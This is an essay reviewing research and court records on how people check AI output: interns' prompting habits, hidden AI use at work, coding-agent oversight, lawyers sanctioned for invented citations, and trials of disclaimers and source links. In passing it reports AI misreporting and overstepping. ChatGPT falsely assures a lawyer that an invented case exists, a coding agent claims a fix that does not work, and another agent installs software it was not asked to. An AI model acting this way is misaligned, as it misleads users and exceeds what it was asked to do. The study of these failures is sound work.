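*Configuration Work* (Alcaras and Ricci, 2025) followed how eight final-year master's students at Sciences Po, an elite university in Paris, used language models for seven months from September 2024. The students also had internships, consulting projects or research jobs in fields such as law and economics. The researchers paid them and gave them professional accounts with ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. The students met regularly away from their workplaces, annotated their chat histories and compared experiences. They gave the researchers more than 600 conversations and 400 pages of notes.

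The group was small and privileged, and months of studying their own habits probably made them more reflective than most interns, but the study could track changes that a single interview would miss. Alcaras and Ricci say that material from later groups, including one of mid-career artists and cultural producers, supports the findings.

The paper uses "configuration work" to mean the effort of making a general-purpose model usable for a particular job. Much of this effort went into splitting up tasks. Alice, a legal intern, had thought of her analysis as a single task, but had to take the model through it step by step because it otherwise tried to do everything at once. Constance, a research assistant in economics, found that putting too much material in one prompt made the answer less like what she wanted, so she began using many more separate chats.

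Short answers to narrow questions are easier to check than one long answer, but the worker then has to make sure they fit together. Camille, another legal intern, found that the model had trouble building on earlier versions and giving an overall answer when she finally asked for one. Someone who checks each paragraph of a legal memo separately may miss a contradiction between two of them.

Prompting, reading and correcting also added many small tasks that got in the way of the work itself. Alcaras and Ricci call this cluttering. The model made writing faster but gave participants more to read, and many doubted they could sustain the attention this required. Errors were harder to catch when the text sounded professional. Camille noticed that ChatGPT could write like a lawyer, and Constance thought it could pass for a typical economist.

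Participants reduced this burden by choosing tasks whose outputs were easier to judge. Some kept to subjects they knew well. Others found unfamiliar tasks less tiring because they applied cruder standards, such as accepting code if it ran. But code that runs may still calculate the wrong thing, such as a turnover rate based on the January headcount. These participants therefore checked unfamiliar work least carefully, although they were also least likely to recognise mistakes in it.

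Participants gained little control over the results with practice. Agnès, who had interned at an embassy, got fewer false answers at first by writing detailed prompts, but later felt that the more precise she was, the more random the results became. Many participants stopped trying to improve their prompts. Tobias, a project assistant, liked to add "this is very important for my work", but found it hard to tell whether this helped. His habit resembles that of the calculator users Norman observed, who pressed the clear button more times than necessary. Adding the phrase also made Tobias feel that he had made enough of an effort, which could make a real check seem less necessary.

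Their expectations did change. Many had at first treated the model as a fellow expert, but later spoke to it as they would to a novice. Camille compared it to an intern, except that an intern would revise an email several times without being told, whereas she had to keep reminding the model of her instructions. The model's failure to learn from corrections bothered the group most. They had learned from experience that a common folk theory, that the model learns about users and remembers them, was a poor guide to these products.

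Participants relied on the model even though their expectations of it had fallen. By the end, most used it for many tasks and said they would miss it. Agnès had not wanted to use ChatGPT for a late project, but she got stuck, asked it for help, and then found it hard to stop because it worked. Tobias said he used it mostly out of habit. Alcaras and Ricci conclude that use had become automatic, without attention or intention. They did not count the errors that participants missed, so the study can't show how much this habit affected checking.

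### What colleagues teach and what they hide

Workers also learn about AI from one another. For *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026), Xia, Constantinides and colleagues interviewed 19 people in December 2024 and January 2025 who used AI at least once a week, mainly for work. The participants included an accountant, a trainee solicitor and several people in marketing. The researchers recruited them through Prolific and excluded anyone whose employer prohibited AI.

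A software architect learned in a weekly meeting that Copilot could help with unit tests, which check whether small pieces of code work. A copywriter said that a team finds a tool's weaknesses much faster if several people try it and compare results. Colleagues also helped check AI output. The accountant confirmed AI answers with senior staff or other colleagues, and a human resources officer went over her AI-assisted work with a supervisor who was not keen on AI.

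Many participants also valued being able to remove signs of AI use from their work. A university lecturer deleted words such as "delves" and "underscores", which he had learned to look for in students' essays. Xia and colleagues distinguish two motives for such editing, though the same edit can serve both. In what they call critique, people change the text because it isn't good enough, while in concealment they change it because they fear that others will think less of them.

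Critiquing a model's output can require expertise. A woman who wrote bids for contracts could tell when colleagues had pasted in ChatGPT's answer to a client's question, because the answer missed what the client had implied or didn't emphasise the right points. Fixing such an answer takes knowledge of the client and the field, so to someone like her, a text without obvious signs of AI is evidence that a competent person has worked on it.

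The absence of words associated with language models, such as "delves", is weak evidence that anyone has verified a report's facts. If an office worker deletes "delves" from a report on staff turnover drafted with a model, any invented reference stays in place, and the next reader loses a clue that might have made them look it up. A manager who thinks the worker wrote the whole report will look for the mistakes that worker usually makes, which probably don't include inventing an article.

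Concealing AI use also keeps colleagues from learning how to check its output. One participant, a social media manager, used AI to fix a colleague's spreadsheet formula and didn't tell her. "She thought I was a genius", he said, and he was happy for her to keep bringing him problems. Because she didn't know AI was involved, she had no particular reason to test the formula, and if he tested it himself, she didn't learn how.

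People also fail to share what they know when they have nothing to hide. A data analyst at a mental health charity had learned to question ChatGPT's spreadsheet formulas because they could look right and be wrong, but her colleagues were never interested in how she got her answers. Others kept quiet to avoid trouble. The trainee solicitor didn't mention AI to older colleagues who would tell her to use books, and a cybersecurity engineer was reluctant to admit to using it while her employer's rules were still in draft.

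Some of Alcaras and Ricci's participants preferred to ask a model questions they would have been embarrassed to ask a colleague. One of them, Alice, liked that it would not judge her. But these may be the questions on which a beginner most needs a colleague's correction.

Xia and colleagues argue that silence about AI makes it harder for organisations to detect errors. The argument is plausible, but they did not measure errors, and their 19 interviews cannot show how common concealment is. They cite research in which the rates of AI use people reported for themselves were up to 40 per cent lower than those they reported for others. Some of that gap probably comes from people hiding their own use, but they may also overestimate how much others use AI.

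### What clicks and logs record

Browsing records don't depend on what people are willing to admit. For Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links*, 900 American adults shared their browsing data for March 2025. Of their 68,879 Google searches, 12,593 produced an AI summary above the ordinary results. People clicked on a source in the summary in 1 per cent of visits to these pages and on an ordinary result in 8 per cent. When there was no summary, they clicked on an ordinary result in 15 per cent of visits.

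The second comparison doesn't prove that summaries stop people from clicking. Longer searches and searches phrased as questions were more likely to produce a summary, and people may click less after such searches anyway. Pew also identified which searches produced summaries by repeating them in April, so some people may have seen something different in March. And because Pew recorded only the next page each person visited, it missed anyone who ran another search before returning to a source.

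Even so, people evidently open these sources very rarely. This matters little when they are checking a shop's closing time. The participants were members of the public searching for anything they liked, and a nurse looking up a dose at work might well open them more often.

Conversation records provide more information about oversight because they include the user's response. *SWE-chat* (2026) collects real sessions with coding agents, which write and change software, and sorts users' objections into corrections, rejections, reports of failure and interruptions. In one session, a user asked for a change to a text file, but the agent began installing software. The user stopped it and repeated the request word for word. In another, the agent reported that it had fixed a feature, and the user replied with a screenshot showing that it still didn't work.

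*SWE-WhatIf* (2026) uses similar categories to decide whether a user's message pushes back against the agent. A question that casts doubt on one of the agent's choices counts as a correction, but asking for an explanation or accepting the work and moving on does not count as pushback. These categories therefore don't distinguish a user who reads every line and finds nothing wrong from one who reads nothing. A low rate of objections could mean that the agent makes few mistakes or that its users don't check its work carefully. Researchers would have to establish separately which outputs were wrong to tell the difference.

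Logs also omit checks made outside the chat. If the accountant asks a senior colleague about an AI answer and the colleague confirms it, the log contains only the answer. If an office worker looks up all five references in a library catalogue, the log doesn't show this unless one is false and the worker tells the assistant.

### Supervising an agent

Like the trivia teams that muted their AI teammates too late, anyone supervising an agent may catch a mistake only after it has taken effect. If an agent emails six people the wrong date for a rescheduled meeting, a worker who notices afterward has to write to all six again.

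For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025, all experienced users of coding agents. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Some developers listed things that the agent must never delete. Many agreed on a plan with it or gave it small tasks that they could test separately, and they reviewed the results afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. Similarly, participants in *From Watching to Steering* (2026) consulted the record of a coding agent's steps when they had a particular question, but did not follow it continuously.

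Reviewing the finished work took a lot of effort. When a developer asked for a correction, the agent might also change something else, so the developer felt obliged to read everything again. One developer spent a long time working through unfamiliar code to make a very small change, such as a different font size.

Developers took shortcuts to save time. Some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Others judged the work by the agent's plan, assuming the agent had followed it. This is also a folk theory, held by people who knew far more about software than most office workers do. The office equivalent would be trusting the message "I have moved the meeting and told everyone" without checking the calendar.

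In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) show how badly such shortcuts can fail. They asked 36 people with at least basic programming skills to complete six tasks each with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks the agent's code was correct, in another third it had an error that made the automatic checks fail, and in the rest it had a hidden error that the checks did not catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed just 28 of the 71 hidden errors with a recorded outcome. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the error, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

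Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they fixed the hidden error and 5.8 minutes on those in which they missed it, though some of the extra time must have been spent fixing it. They also spent a larger share of their time not typing when they fixed the error (62 per cent) than when they missed it (43 per cent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring engagement by typing in activity logs could therefore be misleading about who is checking carefully.

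### What experience teaches

Better programmers fixed more of the hidden errors, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Beginners fixed 16.7 per cent, intermediate programmers 39.1 per cent and advanced programmers 57.1 per cent. These figures are rough because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. If the same is true of other work, someone who knows how to calculate staff turnover will supervise an assistant doing that task better than someone who has only used the assistant every day.

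Experience can also make people less careful. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, including students and professionals. One checked the system's work at first but stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. The user could base that judgement only on the errors they had noticed.

A visible failure can make people careful again. Another interviewee started verifying things after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors in tasks immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This suggests the effect wears off quickly, but the second figure comes from only six people, and the paper's overall percentages imply one more fixed error than these counts include.

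Participants found 28 per cent of hidden errors in the first half of the experiment and 51 per cent in the second, but their confidence hardly changed. Between the two halves, they saw how their first three solutions had performed. This feedback may have helped, but so may practice, and the experiment had no comparison group without feedback.

Workers seldom get such prompt feedback. The participants in Paris kept having to repeat their corrections, and so discovered that the model did not learn from them. But when a report with an invented reference goes to a meeting and nobody looks up the article, the worker's belief that the assistant finds its references in a catalogue seems to be confirmed.

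### Deadlines, responsibility and the cost of checking

When people in these studies explained why they had not checked something, many did not mention how models work. One of the 12 interviewees knew that accepting work unexamined was a bad idea and called the habit "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Another checked less when in a hurry, even if the quality of the work suffered. Teaching these two people how a language model produces text would probably have little effect on how much they check.

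Responsibility also affected how much people checked. One of the developers approved every line of the agent's code because colleagues would make decisions that relied on the developer knowing exactly how the code worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype that only had to work in a demonstration. The two could have had the same theory of the agent and still checked its work differently. But responsibility does not always lead people to examine what an AI system tells them. The breast specialists were responsible for their diagnoses, and they met that responsibility by trusting their own judgement and dismissing the tool's.

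Checking a model's output sometimes takes almost as much work as doing the task without the model. In *Feeding the Brain and Selling the Soul*, St. Gray, Kochever and Zarei (2026) report on the AI tools they tried out in their own research for a car company over nine months, from June 2024 to March 2025. Automatic transcripts of their recordings were about 90 per cent accurate, and the researchers could correct them by hand. An AI analysis of how drivers and passengers point things out to each other was much harder to check. It sounded plausible but did not refer to each instance in the data, so the researchers would have had to repeat the analysis themselves to confirm any surprising finding.

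These researchers were well informed and suspicious of the tool, but verifying the analysis was no less work for them. They recommend against using AI for autonomous analysis. They also wonder whether, if the tool had performed better, they would have bothered to confirm findings that felt right.

People's beliefs seem to matter most for what they check in the time they have. The developers who trusted the plan still checked something, and so did the interns who ran their code to see whether it worked. An extra hour before the meeting would help the office worker only if they spent it checking the references. None of these studies varied people's beliefs while keeping the deadline and the stakes the same, so they cannot show how much each factor contributes.

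## What court records show about professionals who did not check

Judges, unlike researchers, can order people to explain under oath why they did not check something. Since 2023, many lawyers have had to do so after citing cases that a language model had invented. Their statements and filings are public, and in a few instances they show what the lawyer believed, which warning signs appeared and what the lawyer did about them.

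### How a theory survived a failed search

The best-known case is Mata v. Avianca, in New York. The judge's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023) describes how two lawyers filed invented cases and then stood by them for almost three months.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury from a serving cart. Avianca replied that he had sued too late, because an international treaty sets a two-year limit. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused that limit. Schwartz had practised for about 30 years, but only in state courts, and his firm's research service, Fastcase, gave him limited access to federal cases. He had heard about ChatGPT from the press and his family but had never used it. He told the court he had "falsely assumed" that it was "like a super search engine".

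The chat history fits this account. Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue his point, and it did so without citing any cases. He then typed requests such as "provide case law" and "show me more cases", which would make sense in a search engine, and ChatGPT made up cases to match. He typed these requests before anyone had challenged the cases, so they are better evidence of what he believed than his later testimony.

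One of the invented decisions was Varghese v. China Southern Airlines. It came with a docket number, the names of three judges and a citation to the Federal Reporter, which publishes decisions of the federal appeals courts. Schwartz then met a series of signs that something was wrong:

1. He looked for the full text of Varghese and could not find it. His testimony leaves it unclear whether this was before he cited the case on 1 March 2023 or only before he sent the court an excerpt in April. He said he had not believed that the website could invent cases.
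2. On 15 March, Avianca's lawyers wrote that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. Schwartz assumed that ChatGPT was finding them somewhere: "Maybe it's unpublished. Maybe it was appealed. Maybe access is difficult to get."
3. In April, the judge ordered copies of the decisions, and Schwartz understood that the court had looked for them without success. He put together excerpts, with an affidavit stating that these were what an unnamed "online database" made available.
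4. He could not find Zicherman, a case that Varghese cited. The affidavit mentioned this but did not explain it.
5. He asked ChatGPT whether Varghese was real. It replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, two large legal databases.

The search-engine theory could explain all of this. If ChatGPT searches more widely than Fastcase, some of its cases will naturally be missing from Fastcase. Bayes' rule shows how much a failed search should change someone's mind:

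odds of invention after the search = odds before × (chance of finding nothing if the case is invented / chance of finding nothing if it is real)

Schwartz testified that he thought ChatGPT "could not possibly be fabricating cases on its own". Taken literally, that puts the odds that it had invented a case at zero, and no failed search could raise them. If he had instead put the odds at 1 to 1,000 and thought that Fastcase lacked half of all real federal cases, one failed search would have raised them to 2 to 1,000. Avianca's lawyers would rarely miss a real decision, perhaps one time in a hundred, so their failure to find the case would have raised the odds to 200 to 1,000, a probability of about 17 per cent. These figures are made up, but they suggest that even a slight initial doubt would have justified a visit to a law library by the middle of March.

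Schwartz also had reasons to doubt Varghese that were unrelated to how ChatGPT works. A decision in the Federal Reporter, abbreviated "F.3d", is by definition published. Schwartz testified that he had thought "F.3d" meant "federal district, third department", but Castel didn't believe him. The text of the decision was also suspicious because it began with a claim over one man's death and then discussed a different man who had missed a flight because of overbooking.

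### What the judge concluded

Schwartz claimed that until a court order of 4 May he could not imagine that ChatGPT had invented several cases. Castel rejected this because of all the failed searches and found that Schwartz had acted in bad faith, through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. In law, people consciously avoid a fact if they know it is very probably true and choose not to confirm it, unless they actually believe the opposite. Schwartz's theory about ChatGPT was therefore also his defence, which gave him a strong reason to say he had held it until as late as possible.

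His statements also changed. He first told the court that ChatGPT had merely supplemented his research. He then admitted it had been his only source apart from an unsuccessful attempt to use Fastcase, where he had confirmed two of the cases ChatGPT had given him. In May he presented ChatGPT's answer about Varghese as an assurance that had misled him, but in June he said he had already suspected the case was false and the answer had confirmed his suspicion.

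The search-engine theory and the judge's finding can both be right. The theory explains well how the cases got into the brief, but it explains much less well why Schwartz still defended them in late April, when he knew that neither the airline's lawyers nor the court could find them.

Peter LoDuca, the colleague who signed the brief because Schwartz was not admitted to that court, read it for "flow" and grammar but did not open any of the cases. He forwarded Avianca's reply to Schwartz without reading it, and later signed the April affidavit without having seen a draft. He had worked with Schwartz for more than 25 years and assumed that the research was sound. Knowing how language models work would not have helped him unless he had also asked how Schwartz found the cases. Castel found that LoDuca too had acted in bad faith, partly because, to get more time, he had falsely told the court that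 he was on holiday. The two lawyers and their firm had to pay a $5,000 penalty and write to the judges named in the invented opinions.

### Explanations from other lawyers

Few cases are this well documented, but many lawyers have had to give a court some explanation. For 404 Media's *18 Lawyers Caught Using AI Explain Why They Did It*, published in September 2025, reporters collected such explanations from court records. Thirteen of them break down as follows:

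| Explanation | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else did the research or drafting | 7 | A Florida lawyer hired a freelance paralegal for an appeal and did not read the cases in the draft |
| Haste | 3 | An Indiana lawyer had three days to file a brief |
| False belief about the tool | 3 | A California lawyer did not know that AI often invents legal sources |
| Trust in a specialist legal product | 2 | A Washington lawyer had never had a problem with an AI tool from Lexis |

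Three cases are counted twice because the lawyers gave two of these reasons. In another case, the lawyer gave none of these reasons and described an AI-written petition against Apple's chief executive as a "legal experiment". Some lawyers also mentioned illness, bereavement or computer trouble.

Delegation is the most common explanation and reveals the least about folk theories. Like LoDuca, most of these lawyers said they had trusted a person rather than a machine. Someone else had used AI, but the court usually heard from the person who signed the filing instead. Belief in the tool's accuracy may therefore have played a part in more than three cases.

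Belanger (2025), in *You won't believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases in which courts had penalised lawyers, and likewise found that the most popular excuse was not knowing that anyone had used AI. The review also shows that the excuses can be unreliable. A Louisiana lawyer, one of the two in the table who blamed a specialist product, said the false citations came from Westlaw's AI tool. When the judge asked for the research history, she turned out to have relied on a suspended lawyer's research and only assumed that he used Westlaw. She eventually agreed that Westlaw had not produced the citations. A New York lawyer said he did not know that Microsoft's Copilot could invent cases, then blamed malware, and returned to his first explanation after a lunch break.

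The California lawyer who was fined $10,000 did not know about invented sources, but he evidently thought errors were possible. According to Belanger, he had ChatGPT "enhance" his briefs and then ran them through other AI products to look for errors, but never read the new versions himself. His mistake was to think that other chatbots would catch the errors. Some of the students and chatbot users in earlier sections checked answers in the same way.

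### Who gets caught

Both collections draw on a database that the researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. It lists decisions from around the world in which a court discussed the use of AI in more than a passing remark and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Most involve false citations, and others involve invented quotations or misrepresented cases. An opponent's allegation is not normally enough for inclusion, although Charlotin makes some exceptions. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of penalties.

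Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, put the total at 2,334 in late November 2026. The most recent breakdown by type of party comes from Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company that analysed the database on 12 October. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 (59 per cent) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39 per cent) involved lawyers. The imbalance is greater in Canada, where Macintosh Zheng (2026), in *Fictitious case law a systemic problem in Canadian courts*, counted 111 decisions between January 2024 and March 2026, of which 78 per cent involved people without a lawyer. People without a lawyer lack the training that should have made Schwartz suspicious, so the overall total does not measure professional carelessness.

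Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* examined the lawyers in 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025, which involved 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, and another 40 per cent were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, of which 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's AI products.

Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices are short of time and support, which fits the Mata case, where the firm did not pay for Westlaw or LexisNexis. But the analysis doesn't compare these lawyers with all those who file documents in court. Small practices would make up a large share of the cases even if they were no more careless than big firms, because there are so many of them. Large firms may also make as many mistakes but catch more before filing.

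### Failures outside the courts

Unlike lawyers, most people who write office reports have no opponent with a financial interest in finding their mistakes. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of…*, described a consulting case in which a KPMG publication about AI contained many hallucinations. KPMG had helped to run a survey on how often employees skip checking AI output, so it had good reason to know about the problem.

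People who write about AI for a living have made the same mistake. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that a journalist covering AI lost his job after publishing invented quotations in a story about a rogue AI agent, and that a book on how AI reshapes reality contained several made-up or misattributed quotations.

Court records cover only errors that someone complained about, but researchers have searched scientific papers for errors that nobody had reported. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. It conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contained 146,932 invented references, and found that moderators and journals had stopped only a fraction of them. Invented references were especially common among small and early-career teams. This resembles Pfefferkorn's finding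 about small law practices, but the pattern in science can't be due only to differences in who gets caught, because the study did not rely on complaints.

### What the records leave out

No comparable audit exists for court filings. A false citation enters Charlotin's database only if an opponent or judge notices it, a court writes about it and someone finds the decision. Nobody knows how many lawyers used AI and checked every citation, so we cannot use the database to work out what share of AI-assisted filings contain errors, or whether lawyers with a particular belief check less than others.

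The trend is also hard to interpret. American entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026, but Charlotin started the database only in April 2025, and opponents and judges have probably become more alert to false citations since then. The worldwide quarterly count fell from 462 to 435 to 376 over the first three quarters of 2026, with 117 in the fourth by late November.

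This fall may partly reflect delays in adding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gave a total of 712 cases in late December 2025. Subtracting the four quarterly figures for 2026 from the latest total leaves about 940 cases from earlier years, so Charlotin must have added more than 200 of these after the article appeared. If late additions continue at a similar rate, the third-quarter count could still catch up with the second. The fourth quarter shows a steeper drop, to about half the third quarter's daily rate, but the newest decisions are also the most likely to be missing.

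Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better AI, which is plausible, though improvement has not been steady. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* tested eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks and found that GPT-5.1 invented 6.57 per cent of its citations, more than some older models. GPT-5.1 is an old model now, so lawyers may well be using more accurate ones. If so, the number of cases could fall without any lawyer checking more carefully.

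### Is ignorance still the cause?

After the Mata case, the programmer Simon Willison hoped that the publicity would "inoculate" lawyers against similar mistakes. Willison (2025) later called this hope naive in *AI Hallucination Cases*. In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, complained that the problem had grown despite news stories, training courses and pleas from judges.

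The growth does not by itself rule out ignorance, because new people keep adopting these tools. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Some of them may be as inexperienced with it as Schwartz was. However, it is now much harder to believe that a practising lawyer has never heard that AI can invent cases.

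Many lawyers seem to have learned that ChatGPT invents cases without applying this to the tool they were using. An Alabama lawyer told a court that he knew ChatGPT was unreliable but did not expect the same of Ghostwriter Legal, a Microsoft Word add-on that used ChatGPT by default. An Oklahoma lawyer asked ChatGPT to make his writing more persuasive and did not expect it to add citations. A California lawyer said he had taken Google's AI summaries for ordinary search results. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior prosecutor in England cited an invented case in 2026, which the newspaper understood had come from an AI answer to an internet search.

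These folk theories are narrower than Schwartz's, and more news coverage of ChatGPT's mistakes would do little to correct them. It might even make someone feel safe with a product that has a different name. The lawyer who relied on a Lexis tool had also ignored the product's warning to check its citations, because he had never had trouble before. Like the coding-agent user who stopped checking after seeing good work, he could judge the tool only by the errors he had noticed.

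Haste doesn't fully explain the failure to check either, because finding out whether a case exists takes very little time. One lawyer who had not checked argued that typing a citation into a database takes 7.6 seconds. She was trying to reduce what she owed her opponents, so her figure may be low. At $300 an hour, 7.6 seconds costs about 63 cents. The median amount was $3,000 in those of Charlotin's American cases where lawyers had to pay. Even if courts caught only one invented citation in ten, checking would save money as long as more than about one citation in 470 was invented. If checking took ten times as long, the threshold would be one in 47, which is still well below GPT-5.1's rate of about one in 15.

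A lawyer who weighed these risks would look up every case, even on a busy day. Those who didn't must have thought the model was extremely unlikely to invent cases, or else the possibility did not occur to them. Schwartz suggested it did not occur to him when he testified that he "was not looking at it from that point of view". Someone can know that models invent cases and still not think of it while finishing a brief late at night.

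Reading a case to see whether it supports the argument takes much longer, and the records include people who did not do it even though they clearly knew the risk. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who led his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had rules for using the technology and had trained over 200 staff. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate description of the cases. He almost certainly knew the risk by then, but to fix the description he would have had to open the decisions and read them.

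## Trials of changes to the interface

Some of the lawyers who filed invented cases knew that models produce them but did not think of it when a check would have helped. Designers can try to remind users of the risk by adding a warning, showing sources, or making them think about a question before they see the answer.

### How to judge a change

A good interface change makes people accept fewer wrong answers without making them accept fewer right ones. Suppose an assistant gives a worker 100 answers, of which 90 are right. At first the worker rejects two right answers and two wrong ones, and checks whatever they reject. The company then tries a general warning under every answer, and later a cue that marks only the doubtful ones.

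| | Right answers rejected (of 90) | Wrong answers rejected (of 10) | Extra checks | Extra errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 2 | 2 | | |
| General warning | 20 | 4 | 20 | 2 |
| Targeted cue | 4 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

Both changes reduce overreliance, so both would appear successful in a study that looked only at wrong answers. But if each check takes ten minutes, workers would spend 100 minutes checking for every extra error caught with the warning, and 14 minutes with the cue. A worker with no time to check would have to discard the rejected answers, losing 18 right answers to avoid two wrong ones with the warning, and two right answers to avoid five wrong ones with the cue.

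Making people less trusting in general would probably have a similar effect to the warning. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who trusted the chatbot more were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

Most trials make about half of the answers wrong so that participants see enough errors, and this makes caution look better than it would in an office. If 50 of the 100 answers were wrong and the worker rejected the same proportions as before, the general warning would lead the worker to reject ten more right answers and catch ten more errors, so its harm and benefit would look equal.

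### Standing disclaimers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, compared three changes in one experiment with 400 American participants from Prolific. Each person answered two hard logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jelly beans in two jars. They then read advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers had prepared beforehand, and answered again. About half of the advice on the logic questions was wrong. Participants earned a small bonus for right answers.

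One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice followed by a reminder to verify it, since the model might not have the whole context. A third saw highlighting on the words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw an argument that implied an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people answering the logic questions switched to the advice when it differed from their first answer.

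| What participants saw | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66 per cent | 56 per cent | 1.17 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71 per cent | 44 per cent | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52 per cent | 38 per cent | 1.35 |
| Answer implied but not stated | 58 per cent | 37 per cent | 1.54 |

A ratio of 1 would mean that people followed right and wrong advice equally often. Only the disclaimer improved significantly on plain advice (p = 0.04), and it did not reduce the use of right advice. However, this was one of 12 such comparisons across the two tasks, so the result could easily be due to chance. The disclaimer did not improve the ratio for the jars, and the groups' final accuracy on the logic questions did not differ reliably.

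The disclaimer told participants to verify the advice, but the researchers had asked them not to use outside resources. So if the effect is real, it didn't come from verification. The disclaimer may instead have made people reread the argument.

People can also easily stop noticing a sentence that appears under every answer. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unnecessary. They suspect that disclaimers work best on new users or in occasional use, such as with a tutoring chatbot.

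Some people may even find a disclaimer reassuring. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, asked 52 people, most of them with a master's degree, to rate short paragraphs about finance, health and AI. One respondent said that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. The belief that a disclaimer shows such awareness is also a folk theory, and it is misleading when the same disclaimer appears under both right and wrong answers.

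Todkar surveyed people on how much a paragraph's disclaimer had influenced them. Their answers did not differ reliably whether the disclaimer was at the top, at the end in plain type, at the end in bold type, or absent. But the survey was small, and the question seems to have been a poor measure, since respondents rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average even when the paragraph had none.

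In a larger experiment, reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 150 of the 509 people who had seen no AI label before a chat also later reported having seen one. Nearly everyone in that group knew they had been talking to a chatbot, so the label would have given them no new information. A more specific notice, which disclosed that the chatbot intended to persuade the user, made the chatbot less persuasive. A warning is probably more useful when it contains something the reader doesn't already know.

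### Sources beside an answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* reports the most informative trial of adding sources to answers. In August 2024, 308 American adults recruited through Prolific answered eight obscure factual questions, each with two possible answers, with help from a fictitious model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's replies with ChatGPT and Perplexity, and half of its answers were wrong. Each reply came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves.

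| What came with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 per cent | 78.2 per cent |
| An explanation | 78.2 per cent | 82.8 per cent |
| Links to sources | 73.4 per cent | 68.2 per cent |
| An explanation and links | 79.9 per cent | 76.9 per cent |

Participants accepted wrong answers so readily because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong.

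Links on their own led people to accept fewer wrong answers and, if anything, more right ones, as a targeted cue should. The rise for right answers could be due to chance, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers probably isn't (p = 0.002). Assistants usually explain their answers, so adding links to an explanation is the fairer test for most products. This lowered acceptance of wrong answers by about six percentage points and hardly changed acceptance of right ones.

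Whether explanations help also depends on the error rate. They raised acceptance of wrong answers, which the paper treats as a warning against them, but they raised acceptance of right answers more. If 90 of every 100 answers were right, these figures would mean that users accepted about ten more right answers and, on average, half a wrong answer more. That would be worthwhile for most office work, though perhaps not for decisions about drug doses.

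Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but did not open them. The sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so some participants who opened one and still answered wrongly must have overlooked the passage they needed or misread it. Sources that misrepresent the subject or don't support the answer would presumably help less.

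Theta's links were in a list at the end. Putting each source next to the claim it supports should make the relevant passage easier to find. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested this with a data-analysis chatbot whose citations connect each claim to the analysis behind it. In the first experiment, where every statement was correct, people rated the statements as more accurate with citations than without any explanation. A source display also has to help people notice errors, so the researchers planted errors in four of the ten statements for a second experiment.

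Citations could expose only some of the planted errors. In some cases, the code had calculated the correct figure and the chatbot had misreported it, so comparing the two would reveal the mistake. In others, the code had left out a filter, so the claim matched the calculation and both were wrong. For example, if an assistant counted temporary contractors as staff when calculating a turnover rate, a citation to the calculation would seem to confirm the figure, and the worker would have to know that contractors should be excluded to catch the error.

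Better placement may also lower people's trust in the model without changing what they do, as happened in *PaperTrail*.

### Visible contradictions

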